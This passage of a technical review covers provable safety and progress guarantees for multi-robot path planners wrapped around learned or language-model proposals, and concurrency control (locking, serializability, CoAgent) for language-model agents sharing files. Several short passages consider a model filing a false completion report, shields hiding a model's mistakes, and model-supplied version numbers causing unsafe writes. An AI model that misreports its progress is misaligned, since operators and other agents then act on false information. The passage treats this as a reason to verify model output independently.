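CGAR's alternative is a stored *recovery plan*, which returns all the robots to a *core graph*. This is a set of floor positions far enough apart that robots standing on them never touch, with paths between them that avoid the other positions. The safety layer approves a motion only if it passes two checks:

1. The space that the robot sweeps through must not overlap the space that any other moving robot sweeps through or any stationary robot occupies.
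2. A recovery plan must exist from the positions that the robots will have afterwards.

The first check prevents collisions however long each motion takes. The second ensures that there is always a recovery plan, because one exists at the start and every later decision either preserves one or carries out its next step. CGAR searches for recovery plans only up to a limit, so it sometimes rejects a motion that would have been safe. This adds time but doesn't affect the proof.

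The core graph also guarantees progress, which waiting alone cannot do. It has more positions than there are robots, so at least one is always vacant, and the robots can shift around like the tiles of a sliding puzzle. If a goal has been the oldest unfinished one for a set number of seconds, CGAR suspends the normal rules, returns every robot to the core graph and takes the robot with that goal to its destination. In a fleet of n robots, at most n − 1 older goals can come before any goal, and each ends in finite time. CGAR therefore completes every goal it accepts, unless the dispatcher withdraws or replaces it. The proof assumes that every motion eventually finishes and that the checking code is correct.

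An early version enforced the progress guarantee so strictly that the robots moved almost one at a time and completed almost no orders. The final version completed 775 orders an hour with 65 robots, 58.9% more than the warehouse company's own tuned planner. The theorem covers any source of proposals, so it would still hold if a language model replaced the rules of thumb, although the robots might complete fewer orders an hour.

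### Trying every alternative

A veto alone can't ensure that the robots arrive, because the search must also eventually consider every move that a solution might need. A model can rank the moves, but the coordinator must not discard the low-ranked ones.

On the side-bay map, a robot in B can move to A, C or D, or wait. Suppose the coordinator saves time by considering only the three actions the model ranks highest, and the model always ranks entering D, the bay, last. Every solution requires one of the robots to enter D, so the coordinator would search the remaining possibilities and wrongly report that no plan exists.

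A coordinator should therefore report "no plan exists" only when an unpruned search has run to completion. If the search discarded moves or ran out of time, the coordinator can report only "no plan found".

### Costs and focal search

If a model supplies the costs, the planner finds the best plan for those costs. The plan is still reasonably good if the model's errors have known limits. Let c(p) be the true cost of a plan p and c′(p) its cost according to the model, and suppose that for every plan

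a · c(p) ≤ c′(p) ≤ b · c(p).

Suppose the model's costs are always between a and b times the true costs. If a planner guarantees a plan within a factor w of the optimum under the model's costs, the plan's true cost is at most w · (b/a) times the true optimum. For example, if the model's travel times are always between 90% and 120% of the real ones, an optimal planner's plan takes at most a third longer than the fastest possible plan. Without limits on the errors, there is no such bound.

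A model can also guide the search while the costs come from elsewhere. *Focal search*, the method behind ECBS, keeps a list, OPEN, of the candidates it has yet to examine. For each candidate n, it adds the cost so far, g(n), to h(n), an estimate of the remaining cost that never exceeds the true figure. The total is the candidate's f-value, f(n). A second list, FOCAL, contains the candidates in OPEN for which f(n) ≤ w · f_min, where f_min is the lowest f-value in OPEN. *ITA-ECBS* (2024) notes that users can choose any function to rank the candidates in FOCAL, so a model can rank them.

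*Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds* (2025) gives the inequalities behind the guarantee. Until the search finishes, OPEN contains a candidate on the way to an optimal solution, so f_min is at most the optimal cost C\*. If the search takes a solution of cost c from FOCAL, then

c ≤ w · f_min ≤ w · C\*.

The ranking function doesn't appear in these inequalities, so the bound holds however badly the model ranks the candidates. But the bound could fail if a model also supplied the estimate h and overestimated the remaining cost, because f_min could then exceed C\*. When w = 1, FOCAL contains only the candidates with the lowest f value, so the model only breaks ties.

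*Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search* (Araneda, Greco and Baier, 2021) uses neural networks in this way because following a network's choices directly gives no guarantee of solution quality. The paper's most successful method generally chose the candidate whose path was most likely, by the network's estimates, to begin an optimal one.

The search still ends under bad guidance, but it may examine many useless nodes first. On the side-bay map with w = 1.2, the first split of the constraint tree produces two nodes of cost 5, so FOCAL admits nodes that cost up to 6. If the search examines one of the two and the model then ranks nodes of cost 6 first, the other node of cost 5 can remain in OPEN. While it does, f_min stays at 5 and no plan of cost 7 can enter FOCAL.

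*Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) reduces this problem by following the guide with probability p and otherwise examining a candidate with the lowest f-value. This helps most when good candidates have not yet entered FOCAL. The benefit is smaller when f_min already rises quickly, as in the pancake-sorting puzzle.

### Learned path-finding policies

Researchers combined unreliable proposals with reliable planners before language-model agents became common. PRIMAL, an influential system from 2019, used a trained neural network to choose each robot's next move from a view of that robot's surroundings. Such a network, called a *learned policy*, assigns a probability to each of five moves (four directions and waiting). The moves it proposes for different robots can make them collide.

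Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search*, compared three ways of wrapping a learned policy:

- The *naive shield* lets each robot make its chosen move unless this would cause a collision, in which case the robots involved wait. Because a waiting robot can get in the way of another, the shield repeats the check until no conflicts remain.
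- *CS-PIBT* gives PIBT all five probabilities for each robot. PIBT uses them, instead of distances to the goal, to decide which moves to try first, so a robot that cannot have its first choice may get its second.
- LaCAM can use the policy and CS-PIBT to generate the next configuration. The policy changes only the order of the search, so LaCAM remains complete.

The side-bay map shows the difference. Suppose the policy always ranks the next cell on a robot's shortest route first, waiting second and other moves last, and that robot 1 has the higher priority. The table lists the positions of robots 1 and 2 at each step:

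| Method | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive shield | A, C | A, C | A, C | A, C | A, C |
| CS-PIBT | A, C | B, C | B, C | B, C | B, C |
| Plan from LaCAM with the policy | A, C | B, C | D, B | B, A | C, A |

With the naive shield, both robots propose B and have to wait. They are then in the same situation and make the same proposals, so they never move. CS-PIBT gets stuck with robot 1 in B, just as PIBT does without a learned policy, because robot 1's second choice is to wait. LaCAM again escapes by requiring robot 1 to enter D. Two robots on four cells have only 12 configurations, so the search is short however badly the policy ranks the moves.

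CS-PIBT would also succeed with a better policy. If the policy ranked the bay second when robot 1 was in B, the robots would follow the plan in the last row. But success would depend on the quality of the policy, and no theorem guarantees it.

Randomness can help robots escape from loops. Veerapaneni and colleagues found that CS-PIBT worked much better when it randomly ordered moves using the policy's probabilities than when it always tried the most likely move first. With the fixed order, pairs of robots often alternated between the same few positions.

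The researchers tested two policies on a grid of 32 by 32 cells with obstacles in 10% of them. MAGAT is a network in which nearby robots exchange messages, and the other policy was a deliberately simple network without messages. These are the percentages of instances solved, with a dash where the paper gives no figure because the method had already failed with fewer robots:

| Robots | MAGAT, naive shield | MAGAT, CS-PIBT | MAGAT, LaCAM | Simple policy, naive shield | Simple policy, CS-PIBT | Simple policy, LaCAM |
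|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| 100 | 42 | 97 | 100 | – | 88 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 59 | 87 | – | 59 | 99 |
| 300 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 89 |

All three methods prevent collisions, so the table measures only progress. MAGAT with LaCAM solved nothing at 300 robots, even though the combination is complete, because the experiment limited how long it could run.

LaCAM without a learned policy solved every instance with up to 400 robots, and the researchers acknowledged that it was hard to beat when exact distances to the goal were available. But the quality of its plans depended heavily on those distances. When the researchers reduced them by random amounts of up to 10%, PIBT failed completely, while LaCAM remained complete and still found solutions, though they were too inefficient to be useful.

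In 2025, *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* showed that combining a learned policy with search could improve on search alone. On its most crowded random map, the hybrid, LaGAT, solved 93.75% of instances within 30 seconds, compared with 75% for the search-only planner lacam3. On large open maps, where robots rarely get in each other's way, lacam3's first plans were slightly better.

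LaGAT's completeness proof had to be extended to cover how it handles stuck robots. When a robot repeats itself, LaGAT returns to an earlier configuration, stops using the network for that robot there, and discards the constraints it has already tried. Discarding constraints repeatedly could keep the search from ever finishing, but a robot that loses the network's guidance at a configuration never regains that guidance there. Since the fleet is finite, LaGAT can restart from each configuration only finitely often, and it eventually tries every alternative.

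### When the coordinator overrides the model

Overriding a model's choice can put it in a situation it wasn't trained for. Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, tested several learned policies with and without CS-PIBT. Without it, the simulator's simple shield replaced colliding moves with waits. CS-PIBT improved most results, but one policy, MAPF-GPT, did worse with it on maze maps with few robots.

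MAPF-GPT's input includes the robot's recent moves. After an override, that history can contain a move the policy would not have chosen, which makes the input unlike its training data. Vyaltsev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it separately. A language-model agent's context often includes its past actions too, so a refused action might similarly affect what it does next. The robots still avoid collisions, because the safety proof covers any proposal, but they may take longer to reach their goals.

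Training with the shield in place should reduce the mismatch. In *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Suzuki and Okumura (2026) do this in the reinforcement-learning stage. CS-PIBT chooses the actual moves throughout each complete training run, so the policy learns from the positions it reaches with the shield in place.

A shield can also hide a model's mistakes. Vyaltsev and colleagues' own policy solved 94% of instances with 192 robots in a simulated warehouse, although it proposed moves that would have caused an average of 1,175 collisions per run. In another test, with 64 robots on random maps, the researchers replaced half of the messages between robots with noise. Collisions prevented by the simulator rose from 219 to 821 per run, and the success rate fell from 98% to 77%. A clean safety record is therefore weak evidence of how well the model behind a shield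 performs, and operators also need to count the moves the shield blocks.

### Propose, check and retry

Language models often propose a whole plan at once. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes a loop in which a model writes a plan, external programs called *critics* check it, and the model tries again if they find an error. If the critics never accept an invalid plan, every plan that leaves the loop is valid, but only by the critics' standards. They can't detect a wrong goal or a violation of a rule that nobody gave them.

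The model must also be unable to change what the critics check. *SLED-IFV* (2026) uses this kind of loop to verify computer hardware. A model suggests ways to break a proof into easier parts, a separate program ensures that the suggestions don't alter the property being proved or add assumptions, and a solver proves each part. Bad suggestions can waste time but cannot get a false proof accepted. In one case, the model's suggestions cut the proof time from 1,224 seconds to about two.

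*Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Khatana, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to vehicles in a driving simulator. Two language models each plan one vehicle's tour of two, five or nine places. An ordinary path planner turns the tours into exact routes, and a checker predicts whether the vehicles will come within 7 metres of each other. If so, the checker sends the place and time to one of the models, which revises its plan while the other plan stays the same.

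The checker evaluates predicted motion, so an accepted plan is safe only if the vehicles follow the prediction closely enough. When the researchers flew a physical drone, tracking errors and air disturbances made it deviate from its planned path. They flew only one drone, so the test did not involve coordination.

Nothing guarantees that such a loop will end. It stops when the checker finds no conflict, which can't happen if the problem has no solution. Even if a solution exists, the model may never propose it. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) points out this limitation for all systems of this type. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the loop would need 45 attempts to reach a 90% chance. If the model could not produce a valid plan at all, more attempts would not help. The two cases could look the same for a long time.

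Revising one plan at a time can also make success impossible. Suppose that on the side-bay map the checker always sends robot 1's plan back to its model for revision, while robot 2 keeps the route C, B, A. As with prioritized planning, every route for robot 1 conflicts with robot 2's plan, so even a perfect model would fail. The robots can succeed only if robot 2 waits while robot 1 enters the bay.

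*Tensor-Coord* (Rastogi, 2026) tested a similar loop. Models planned deliveries for robots on a five-by-five grid, and a program translated the conflicts into written constraints for the next attempt. The loop produced conflict-free plans in all cases with two robots, 80% with three and 60% with four. But four robots on 25 cells have only 303,600 configurations, few enough for LaCAM to search them all if necessary.

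The coordinator can remedy this by passing the problem to a complete solver after a fixed number of failed attempts. If the solver has enough time, the combined system then either finds a plan or reports that none exists, whatever the model does. CGAR's deadline for the oldest goal works the same way.

A coordinator can sometimes also guarantee how close a model's plan is to optimal by comparing its cost with a lower bound on the optimal cost, as bounded-suboptimal planners do with their own plans. On the side-bay map, the two agents' shortest routes, ignoring collisions, cost 4 in total, so a model's plan that costs 7 is within a factor of 1.75 of optimal. The plan is actually optimal, but proving that requires a tighter lower bound, which Conflict-Based Search can provide.

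### Slow agents and action dependency graphs

A valid plan can still fail if a robot runs late. In the side-bay plan, robot 2 enters B in the same step that robot 1 leaves B for the bay. If robot 1 stalls in B and robot 2 keeps to the timetable, they collide.

An *action dependency graph* replaces the timetable with an order of events. Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues (2025), in *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding*, describe its two kinds of dependency. A robot must finish each move before starting its next one, and it may enter a shared cell only after the robot scheduled to use that cell earlier has finished leaving. For the side-bay plan, the graph requires this order:

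| Move | Can start when |
|---|---|
| Robot 1 from A to B | Immediately |
| Robot 1 from B to D | Robot 1 has reached B |
| Robot 2 from C to B | Robot 1 has reached D |
| Robot 2 from B to A | Robot 2 has reached B |
| Robot 1 from D to B | Robot 2 has reached A |
| Robot 1 from B to C | Robot 1 has reached B |

The graph omits two dependencies that follow from those in the table: robot 1 must leave A before robot 2 enters it, and robot 2 must leave C before robot 1 enters it. It also omits robot 2's initial wait. *Streamlining the Action Dependency Graph Framework* (Dunkel, 2024) proves that waits in the original plan are generally redundant, because the dependencies already make robots wait where necessary.

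If every move takes one step, the plan now takes six steps instead of four, just as it would if the formal model forbade following conflicts. Zahrádka and colleagues recommend using plans without such conflicts, so that planned and actual durations match more closely.

In *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule*, Berndt, van Duijkeren and colleagues (2020) prove that robots never collide and finish in finite time if they obey the graph, the graph has no cycles, and delays are finite in number and length. Whenever two robots use the same cell, a dependency keeps the later one from entering until the earlier one has left. While any moves remain, a graph without cycles contains one whose prerequisites are complete, so at least one robot can proceed.

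The condition about cycles excludes some valid plans. If three robots fill a triangle of cells and all rotate at once, each must wait for the next to leave, so none can start. PIBT and LaCAM can produce such rotations, so a coordinator must check for them before it builds the graph. Berndt and colleagues note that a small change to the planner avoids them when the map has more cells than robots.

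In a fleet that uses language models, a slow answer is just another delay. If robot 1's model takes 30 seconds to approve the move into the bay, robot 2 waits in C for 30 seconds. A model that never answers violates the assumption of finite delays, and every robot that depends on it may wait forever. The coordinator therefore needs a time limit, after which it moves the robot itself or plans around it.

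Delays also make an optimal plan less efficient. One late robot can hold up another at a crossing, and in extreme cases the delay spreads to the whole fleet. Berndt and colleagues reduce these knock-on delays by reversing the order in which robots use a crossing. They allow only reversals that keep the graph free of cycles and do not make a completed move depend on an unfinished one. A language model could suggest reversals too, and the coordinator could apply the same test before accepting them.

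Another option is to replan, but this takes computing time and may not help. *Should I Replan?* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate the benefit in advance. In experiments, it achieved up to 94.6% of the possible reduction in the impact of delays. A wrong estimate affects only efficiency, because the dependency graph still controls the robots. *Precomputing Multi-Agent Path Replanning Using Temporal Flexibility* (2026) builds on a method by Hanou and colleagues that prepares alternatives before the robots start. Their method gives a delayed robot the fastest new route that doesn't disturb the others, or reports that no such route exists and a fuller replan is needed. Replanning other robots as well can sometimes produce a more efficient overall plan.

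Deviation from the plan is more serious than delay. Suppose robot 1 is in B and its model sends it straight to C instead of into the bay. Robot 2 is still in C, waiting for robot 1 to reach D, so the robots collide. The graph has no dependency to prevent this, because the plan never included that move at that point. If the coordinator vetoes the move, the robots are safe, but as long as the model keeps proposing it, robot 1 never reaches D and robot 2 never leaves C. The coordinator has to either make robot 1 follow the plan or compute a new one from the current positions.

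A false report has a similar effect. The graph releases a move when a robot reports finishing an earlier one. If robot 1's model reports that the robot has reached the bay while it is still in B, the coordinator sends robot 2 into an occupied cell, even though both robots appear to be obeying the graph. The reports should therefore come from position sensors or the program that drives the motors, not from the model.

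## Proofs for agents that share messages, files and services

Two robots must never occupy the same cell at once, but two agents can safely read the same file at the same time or edit it one after the other. Database researchers therefore look for conflicts between actions. Two actions by different agents *conflict* if they involve the same object, such as a file, a database row or a running service, and at least one of them changes it. The order of conflicting actions matters, but a conflict isn't an error in itself.

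*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two common errors. In a *stale read*, an agent reads a configuration file and starts writing a program that uses it. Another agent then changes the file, but the finished program still uses the old settings. In a *lost update*, two agents read the same version of a file and edit different parts of it, and whichever saves last erases the other's work.

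The path-finding proofs need changes to cover these errors. A path planner knows the whole map and every goal before the robots move, whereas an agent often discovers which files it needs while it works. A robot is also safe while it waits in its cell, but an agent that waits still has the old value in its context and may act on it later.

Agents may produce errors even when they run tasks in the right order. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the web framework Django in which one agent removes an attribute from a shared component and others then update the code that uses the component. One of them starts after the removal, as planned, but its code still reads the deleted attribute. The plan recorded the order of the tasks but not what each task read. Mraz and colleagues call everything a task reads and writes its *footprint*. Proofs about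 shared data generally assume that the coordinator knows each task's footprint.

### Waiting in a circle

A *lock* gives an agent exclusive use of an object until the agent releases it. Locks prevent lost updates, but they can cause deadlock. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, list four conditions that a deadlock requires:

- Only one agent can use an object at a time.
- Agents keep the objects they hold while they wait for more.
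- Nothing can take an object away from an agent.
- The agents form a circle in which each waits for an object that the next one holds.

Ruling out any one of these prevents deadlock. To rule out the circle, a designer can number all the objects and forbid agents to request an object with a lower number than one they already hold. Temple University's *CIS 307* course notes state this rule and suggest a proof by contradiction. Suppose that n agents wait in a circle. Agent 1 waits for object r_1, which agent 2 holds, agent 2 waits for r_2, which agent 3 holds, and so on, until agent n waits for r_n, which agent 1 holds. Agent 2 holds r_1 while it requests r_2, so r_1 < r_2. Continuing around the circle gives

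r_1 < r_2 < … < r_n < r_1,

which is impossible.

For example, if two agents both need files A and B, each must request A first. The agent that requests A second waits without holding B, so the other can take B and finish. The same rule solves the dining-philosophers problem, a classic exercise that researchers now give to language models.

A coordinator can refuse requests that break the order, so the proof holds whatever the agents request. As with stalled robots, the coordinator also needs a time limit for agents that stop working while they hold a lock. The rule is awkward for an agent that holds B and then discovers it needs A, because it has to release B first, and B may change before the agent gets it back.

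Agents that find their material by searching often have this problem. Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes how the database company Chroma handled it in Foundation, a system whose agents maintain a shared wiki. Foundation uses a rule called *wound-wait*. If an agent requests a page that another agent holds, it takes the page if its task arrived earlier and waits if its task arrived later. Agents therefore only wait for agents with older tasks, so they can't wait in a circle.

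### Message workflows that cannot deadlock

Agents can also deadlock without locks, if each is waiting for a message from another. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a language in which this cannot happen. A *message sequence chart* is a diagram with a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message. In the language, a developer writes one *global workflow* that describes the messages and actions of all the agents.

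The workflow treats every model call, tool call and human decision as *opaque*, meaning the proof assumes nothing about the result except its data type. A single statement covers both sending and receiving a message, so neither can occur without the other. Every branch and loop names one agent that decides which way to go.

Their first example is a review workflow with four participants:

1. Planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs a review.
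2. If it does, Planner sends the plan to Reviewer, a person, who writes a critique and sends it to Orchestrator. Otherwise, Planner records that there was no review.
3. In either case, Planner sends the plan to Executor, which carries it out and sends the result to Orchestrator.
4. Orchestrator writes a summary based on the critique, if there is one, and the result.

A procedure called *projection* turns this workflow into a separate program for each participant. It keeps the steps that involve the participant and adds messages that announce decisions:

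| Participant | Local program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Write the plan and decide on a review. Tell Reviewer and Orchestrator the decision. Send the plan to Reviewer or record that there was no review. Send the plan to Executor. |
| Reviewer | Wait for the decision. If there is a review, receive the plan and send a critique to Orchestrator. |
| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to Orchestrator. |
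| Orchestrator | Wait for the decision. If there is a review, receive the critique. Then receive the result and write the summary. |

The added messages are necessary because Executor may finish before Reviewer has opened the plan. Without them, Orchestrator would receive a result with no indication of whether a critique will follow.

Bollig and colleagues prove that the local programs are deadlock-free, meaning that every partial run can continue to a complete one. They use induction on the structure of the workflow. The difficult case is a workflow with two parts in sequence, because some agents may start the second part while others are still in the first. An agent that has moved on has already sent every message the first part required of it, and messages between any two agents arrive in order. The slower agents can therefore still finish. The researchers checked all their results in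 Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The theorem concerns only the messages between agents. It does not cover the quality of the plan, the critique or the result, and two actions could still overwrite each other's changes to a file. It also assumes that loops end and every call returns, so a model that never answers can still stop the workflow.

A workflow can also be deadlock-free but badly designed. In the example, the critique goes to Orchestrator, so Executor may carry out a plan that Reviewer would have rejected. A developer who wants Reviewer to approve the plan first has to make Executor wait for a message from Reviewer, and projection then preserves that order.

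A model can also write the workflow. An ordinary program checks the syntax and data types, and any workflow that passes gets the same guarantee. In a small test, Bollig and colleagues asked six older models to divide an arithmetic calculation among three calculators. Three models never produced an acceptable workflow. The other three produced 28 acceptable workflows. All 28 ran to completion, but six of them returned the wrong answer because they misapplied an instruction about division by zero.

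### Serializability and the canary case

The usual standard for shared data is serializability, which means the result is the same as if the agents had worked one at a time, in some order. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *CoAgent* how two competent agents can violate it. Their example ran on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. Each running program, or *deployment*, uses an *image*, a packaged version of its software.

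A faulty update has given three deployments, including one called geo, a bad image. Agent A has to find and repair every affected deployment. Agent B has to use whatever image geo currently has to create a *canary*, a copy of geo that will later receive a small share of live traffic.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lists the deployments | A finds three to repair, and the canary does not exist yet |
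| 2 | B reads geo's image | B has the bad image |
| 3 | B creates the canary | The canary has the bad image |
| 4 | A repairs the three deployments | The canary still has the bad image |

Both agents report success. If A had run first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had run first, A would have found the canary and repaired it as well. Either order would have left the canary with a good image, so the actual result is not serializable. Assigning each agent its own objects to change would not have helped, because A and B never changed the same object.

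A *precedence graph* shows the error. It has an arrow from one agent to another whenever an action by the first conflicts with a later action by the second. A listed the deployments before B added one, so there is an arrow from A to B. B read geo's image before A changed it, so there is also an arrow from B to A, which means each agent would have to come before the other.

If the graph has no cycle, the result is serializable. The agents can be put in an order that agrees with every arrow. As in Multi-Agent Forward Search, repeatedly swapping neighbouring actions that do not conflict can then group each agent's actions together in that order without changing the result.

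### Two-phase locking and optimistic control

*Two-phase locking* prevents cycles by making agents wait. An agent needs a shared lock to read an object and an exclusive lock to change it. Several agents can hold shared locks on an object at once, but an exclusive lock blocks all other locks on it. Once an agent releases any lock, it may not acquire another. In 1976, Eswaran, Gray and colleagues showed in *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System* that consistency requires this restriction.

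This works because the agents can be ordered by when each acquires its last lock. If an action by A conflicts with a later action by B, A must have released its lock before B could get one. A acquired no locks after that, so A acquired its last lock before B did. Every arrow in the precedence graph therefore points from an agent earlier in this order to a later one, so the arrows can't form a cycle.

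In the canary case, A's lock has to cover deployments that do not exist yet. Eswaran and colleagues proposed *predicate locks* for this purpose. A predicate lock covers everything that fits a description, such as all deployments in a cluster. While A holds one, B cannot create the canary. But B holds a shared lock on geo's image, so A cannot repair geo until B releases that lock. The agents deadlock after about 16 seconds, and the coordinator has to cancel B's work and restart it.

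*Optimistic concurrency control* lets agents work without locks but keeps their changes private. When an agent finishes, the coordinator checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. If not, it publishes all the agent's changes in one step. Otherwise, it discards them and the agent starts again. An agent that passes has read only values that are still current, so the result is the same as if it had done all its work at the moment of the check. The serial order is the order in which agents pass the check.

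This proof requires a record of everything the agent read, which *Global Coherence* (2026) calls the hard condition for language-model agents. Lyu and colleagues cite S-Bus, a system that reconstructs reads from network traffic. It missed 74% of reads on one coding workload.

Optimistic control also needs somewhere to keep unpublished changes, which a live cluster lacks because a command must take effect before an agent can see whether it worked.

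Both methods suit databases, where a transaction usually takes milliseconds. Language-model agents may hold locks for minutes while they generate text, and a failed check can waste all the text they have generated. They also tend to read far more than they need, which creates more conflicts.

### Notify and repair

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, lets agents keep working and has them repair mistakes afterwards. It puts the agents in a fixed order before they start, and the final result should match running them one at a time in that order. The coordinator follows these rules:

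- When an agent reads an object, it sees changes by agents before it in the order but not by agents after it.
- If an agent changes an object that a later agent in the order has already read, the coordinator sends the later agent the new value. That agent decides whether the change matters and corrects any work that depended on the old value.
- If two agents' changes to an object arrive in the wrong order, the coordinator undoes the one that should come second, makes the other change, and then reapplies the first.

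Each tool that makes a change must prepare a way to undo it. Some actions, such as sending a payment, cannot be undone, so the coordinator delays them until every earlier agent in the order has finished.

In the canary case, A comes first. When A repairs geo, the coordinator tells B that the image has changed. B checks its work, finds that only the canary's image is wrong, and corrects it with one command. B finishes the correction 6.4 seconds after A's change and keeps the rest of its work.

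Without a fixed order, agents could keep notifying each other forever. Suppose x and y are both 8, and one agent must set x to half of y while another must set y to half of x. If each responds to the other's changes, both numbers keep shrinking. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 4 and ignores the second. The second agent learns that x is now 4 and sets y to 2, as it would have if the agents had taken turns.

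The proof makes three assumptions:

1. Each agent would complete its task if it ran alone from a suitable starting point.
2. Agents act only through tools that declare what they read and change, and they read each notification before acting again.
3. A notified agent correctly judges whether the change matters and corrects exactly the steps that depended on the old value.

Once every agent has finished and no notifications remain, the run is equivalent to one in which each action happened at its agent's place in the order. The undo rule ensures this for changes. For reads, it follows from the third assumption, because a correctly repaired plan is the one the agent would have made with the right value. Every arrow in the precedence graph then points from an earlier agent in the order to a later one, so the graph has no cycle.

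Because of the third assumption, CoAgent's guarantee fails if a model ignores a notification that matters, which makes it weaker than a robot coordinator's veto. In the researchers' tests, DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model, made this mistake in five of 100 trials. They expect stronger models to make it less often. Two-phase locking and optimistic control do not depend on a model's judgement of which notifications matter.

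Part of the second assumption can also depend on a model. When agents need a new tool, another language-model agent writes it and declares what the tool reads and changes. The coordinator can enforce the declaration, but if the declaration omits an indirect effect, the coordinator can't identify which agents to notify.

### Results on ten workloads

Lyu and colleagues took five tasks each from a benchmark for office software and one for repairing cloud systems. For each task, they wrote a second task that would conflict with it, then ran each pair ten times with every method:

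| Method | Average speed, relative to one agent at a time | Time in the canary case | Canary's final image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 50.2 seconds | Good |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 seconds | Bad |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | 53.1 seconds | Good |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 63.7 seconds | Good |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 seconds | Good |

Without coordination, 13% of trials had a correct result. CoAgent's success rate was about 5% below that of running one agent at a time, and it used 1.15 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. Locking led to an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Optimistic control restarted an agent an average of 0.95 times per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

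The researchers designed every pair to conflict, so these results don't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary work. Each trial also had only two agents. With more agents, one correction could trigger others further down the order, and a model could misjudge a notification each time.

### The debate over database methods

Yang and colleagues advise database researchers to "adapt, not transplant" their methods. They argue that better models will not solve the problem, because conflicts become almost certain as fleets grow, however capable each agent is. Mraz and colleagues add that people will give better models longer tasks and more parallel work, which creates more shared data to coordinate.

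Some evidence suggests that models already avoid many conflicts. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line coding tools and found that only Claude Code's own editing function rejected edits when the file had changed since the model read it. Yet the models preserved another party's edit in all 99 valid runs, either by rereading the file or by appending to it.

Even if an agent rereads the data before writing, another program can change it between the two steps. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, made another program do this in their trials. Checking before writing was unsafe in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as writing without a check. An ordinary program therefore has to do the check and the write in a single step.

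That program can also check whether a change matters. Suppose an agent wants to release a dataset that has passed validation. A new audit note would change the dataset's version number without making the release unsafe, but a failed validation would make it unsafe. Zheng and colleagues compared a guard that checks the version number with one that checks the conditions for a safe release. The version guard blocked 80% of actions after harmless changes, and the condition guard blocked none. Neither allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had declared, but the condition guard missed all five hazards they had left out. The condition guard doesn't rely on a model's judgement, but someone has to list every relevant condition in advance.

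The source of the version number also matters. When the guard used the number a model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, but none did when the system recorded the number itself.

Researchers also disagree about how much overhead classical methods add. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) found that a form of optimistic control added about 8% to token use on one workload. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens as running without protection with GPT-4o, and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Khan's formal model, an operation consists of reading some data, generating a response and writing the result, so a retry repeats relatively little. Lyu and colleagues' tests restarted an agent's whole task, which probably explains much of the difference. Splitting long tasks into short transactions could therefore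 reduce the overhead, but serializability would then apply only to each part.

Another option is to avoid conflicts before agents start work. In Muku's nine scripted scenarios, a planner that scheduled the work in advance succeeded every time, while a system that warned agents about conflicts succeeded in four. The warnings came too late when agents edited at the same time, and with 32 agents rewriting one file, they prevented none of the 31 conflicts. CoAgent's notifications can also arrive after a change, but agents then repair the damage.

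Planning ahead works only if the plan includes the dependencies between subtasks. On the Django task, Mraz and colleagues found that running subtasks in parallel took about 40% less time than running them in sequence but led to errors. When shown the failed plan, the planning model identified the missing dependencies. The revised plan succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running the subtasks in sequence. *Claim Plane* (2026) allows for incomplete plans by requiring agents to request approval again before making changes outside their approved scope.

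Full serializability may also be more than some agents need. Mraz and colleagues consider it a poor fit for long tasks that contain other tasks. Hellerstein (2026), in *AI and the Mixed-Consistency Future*, expects different data to need different guarantees. Agents can add entries to a log with little coordination, but two agents restructuring the same code need much more. *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (2026) proposes several levels of protection, which differ, for example, in whether an agent keeps seeing the version of a resource it first used. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) suggests training a model to choose the level of protection for each task, but a wrong choice could remove a guarantee the task needs.

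Chroma's wiki does not provide *atomicity*, the guarantee that either all of a task's changes take effect or none do. When an agent loses a page under the wound-wait rule, its finished edits stay in place, because they are usually still useful and redoing them would take a lot of work. The agent then tries again and has to recognize what it has already done. Escriva reports that the resulting inconsistencies appear harmless. An earlier version used Git, which detects conflicts when agents merge their work. Escriva describes eight updates that agents abandoned, seven of them because of a conflict or an outdated read.

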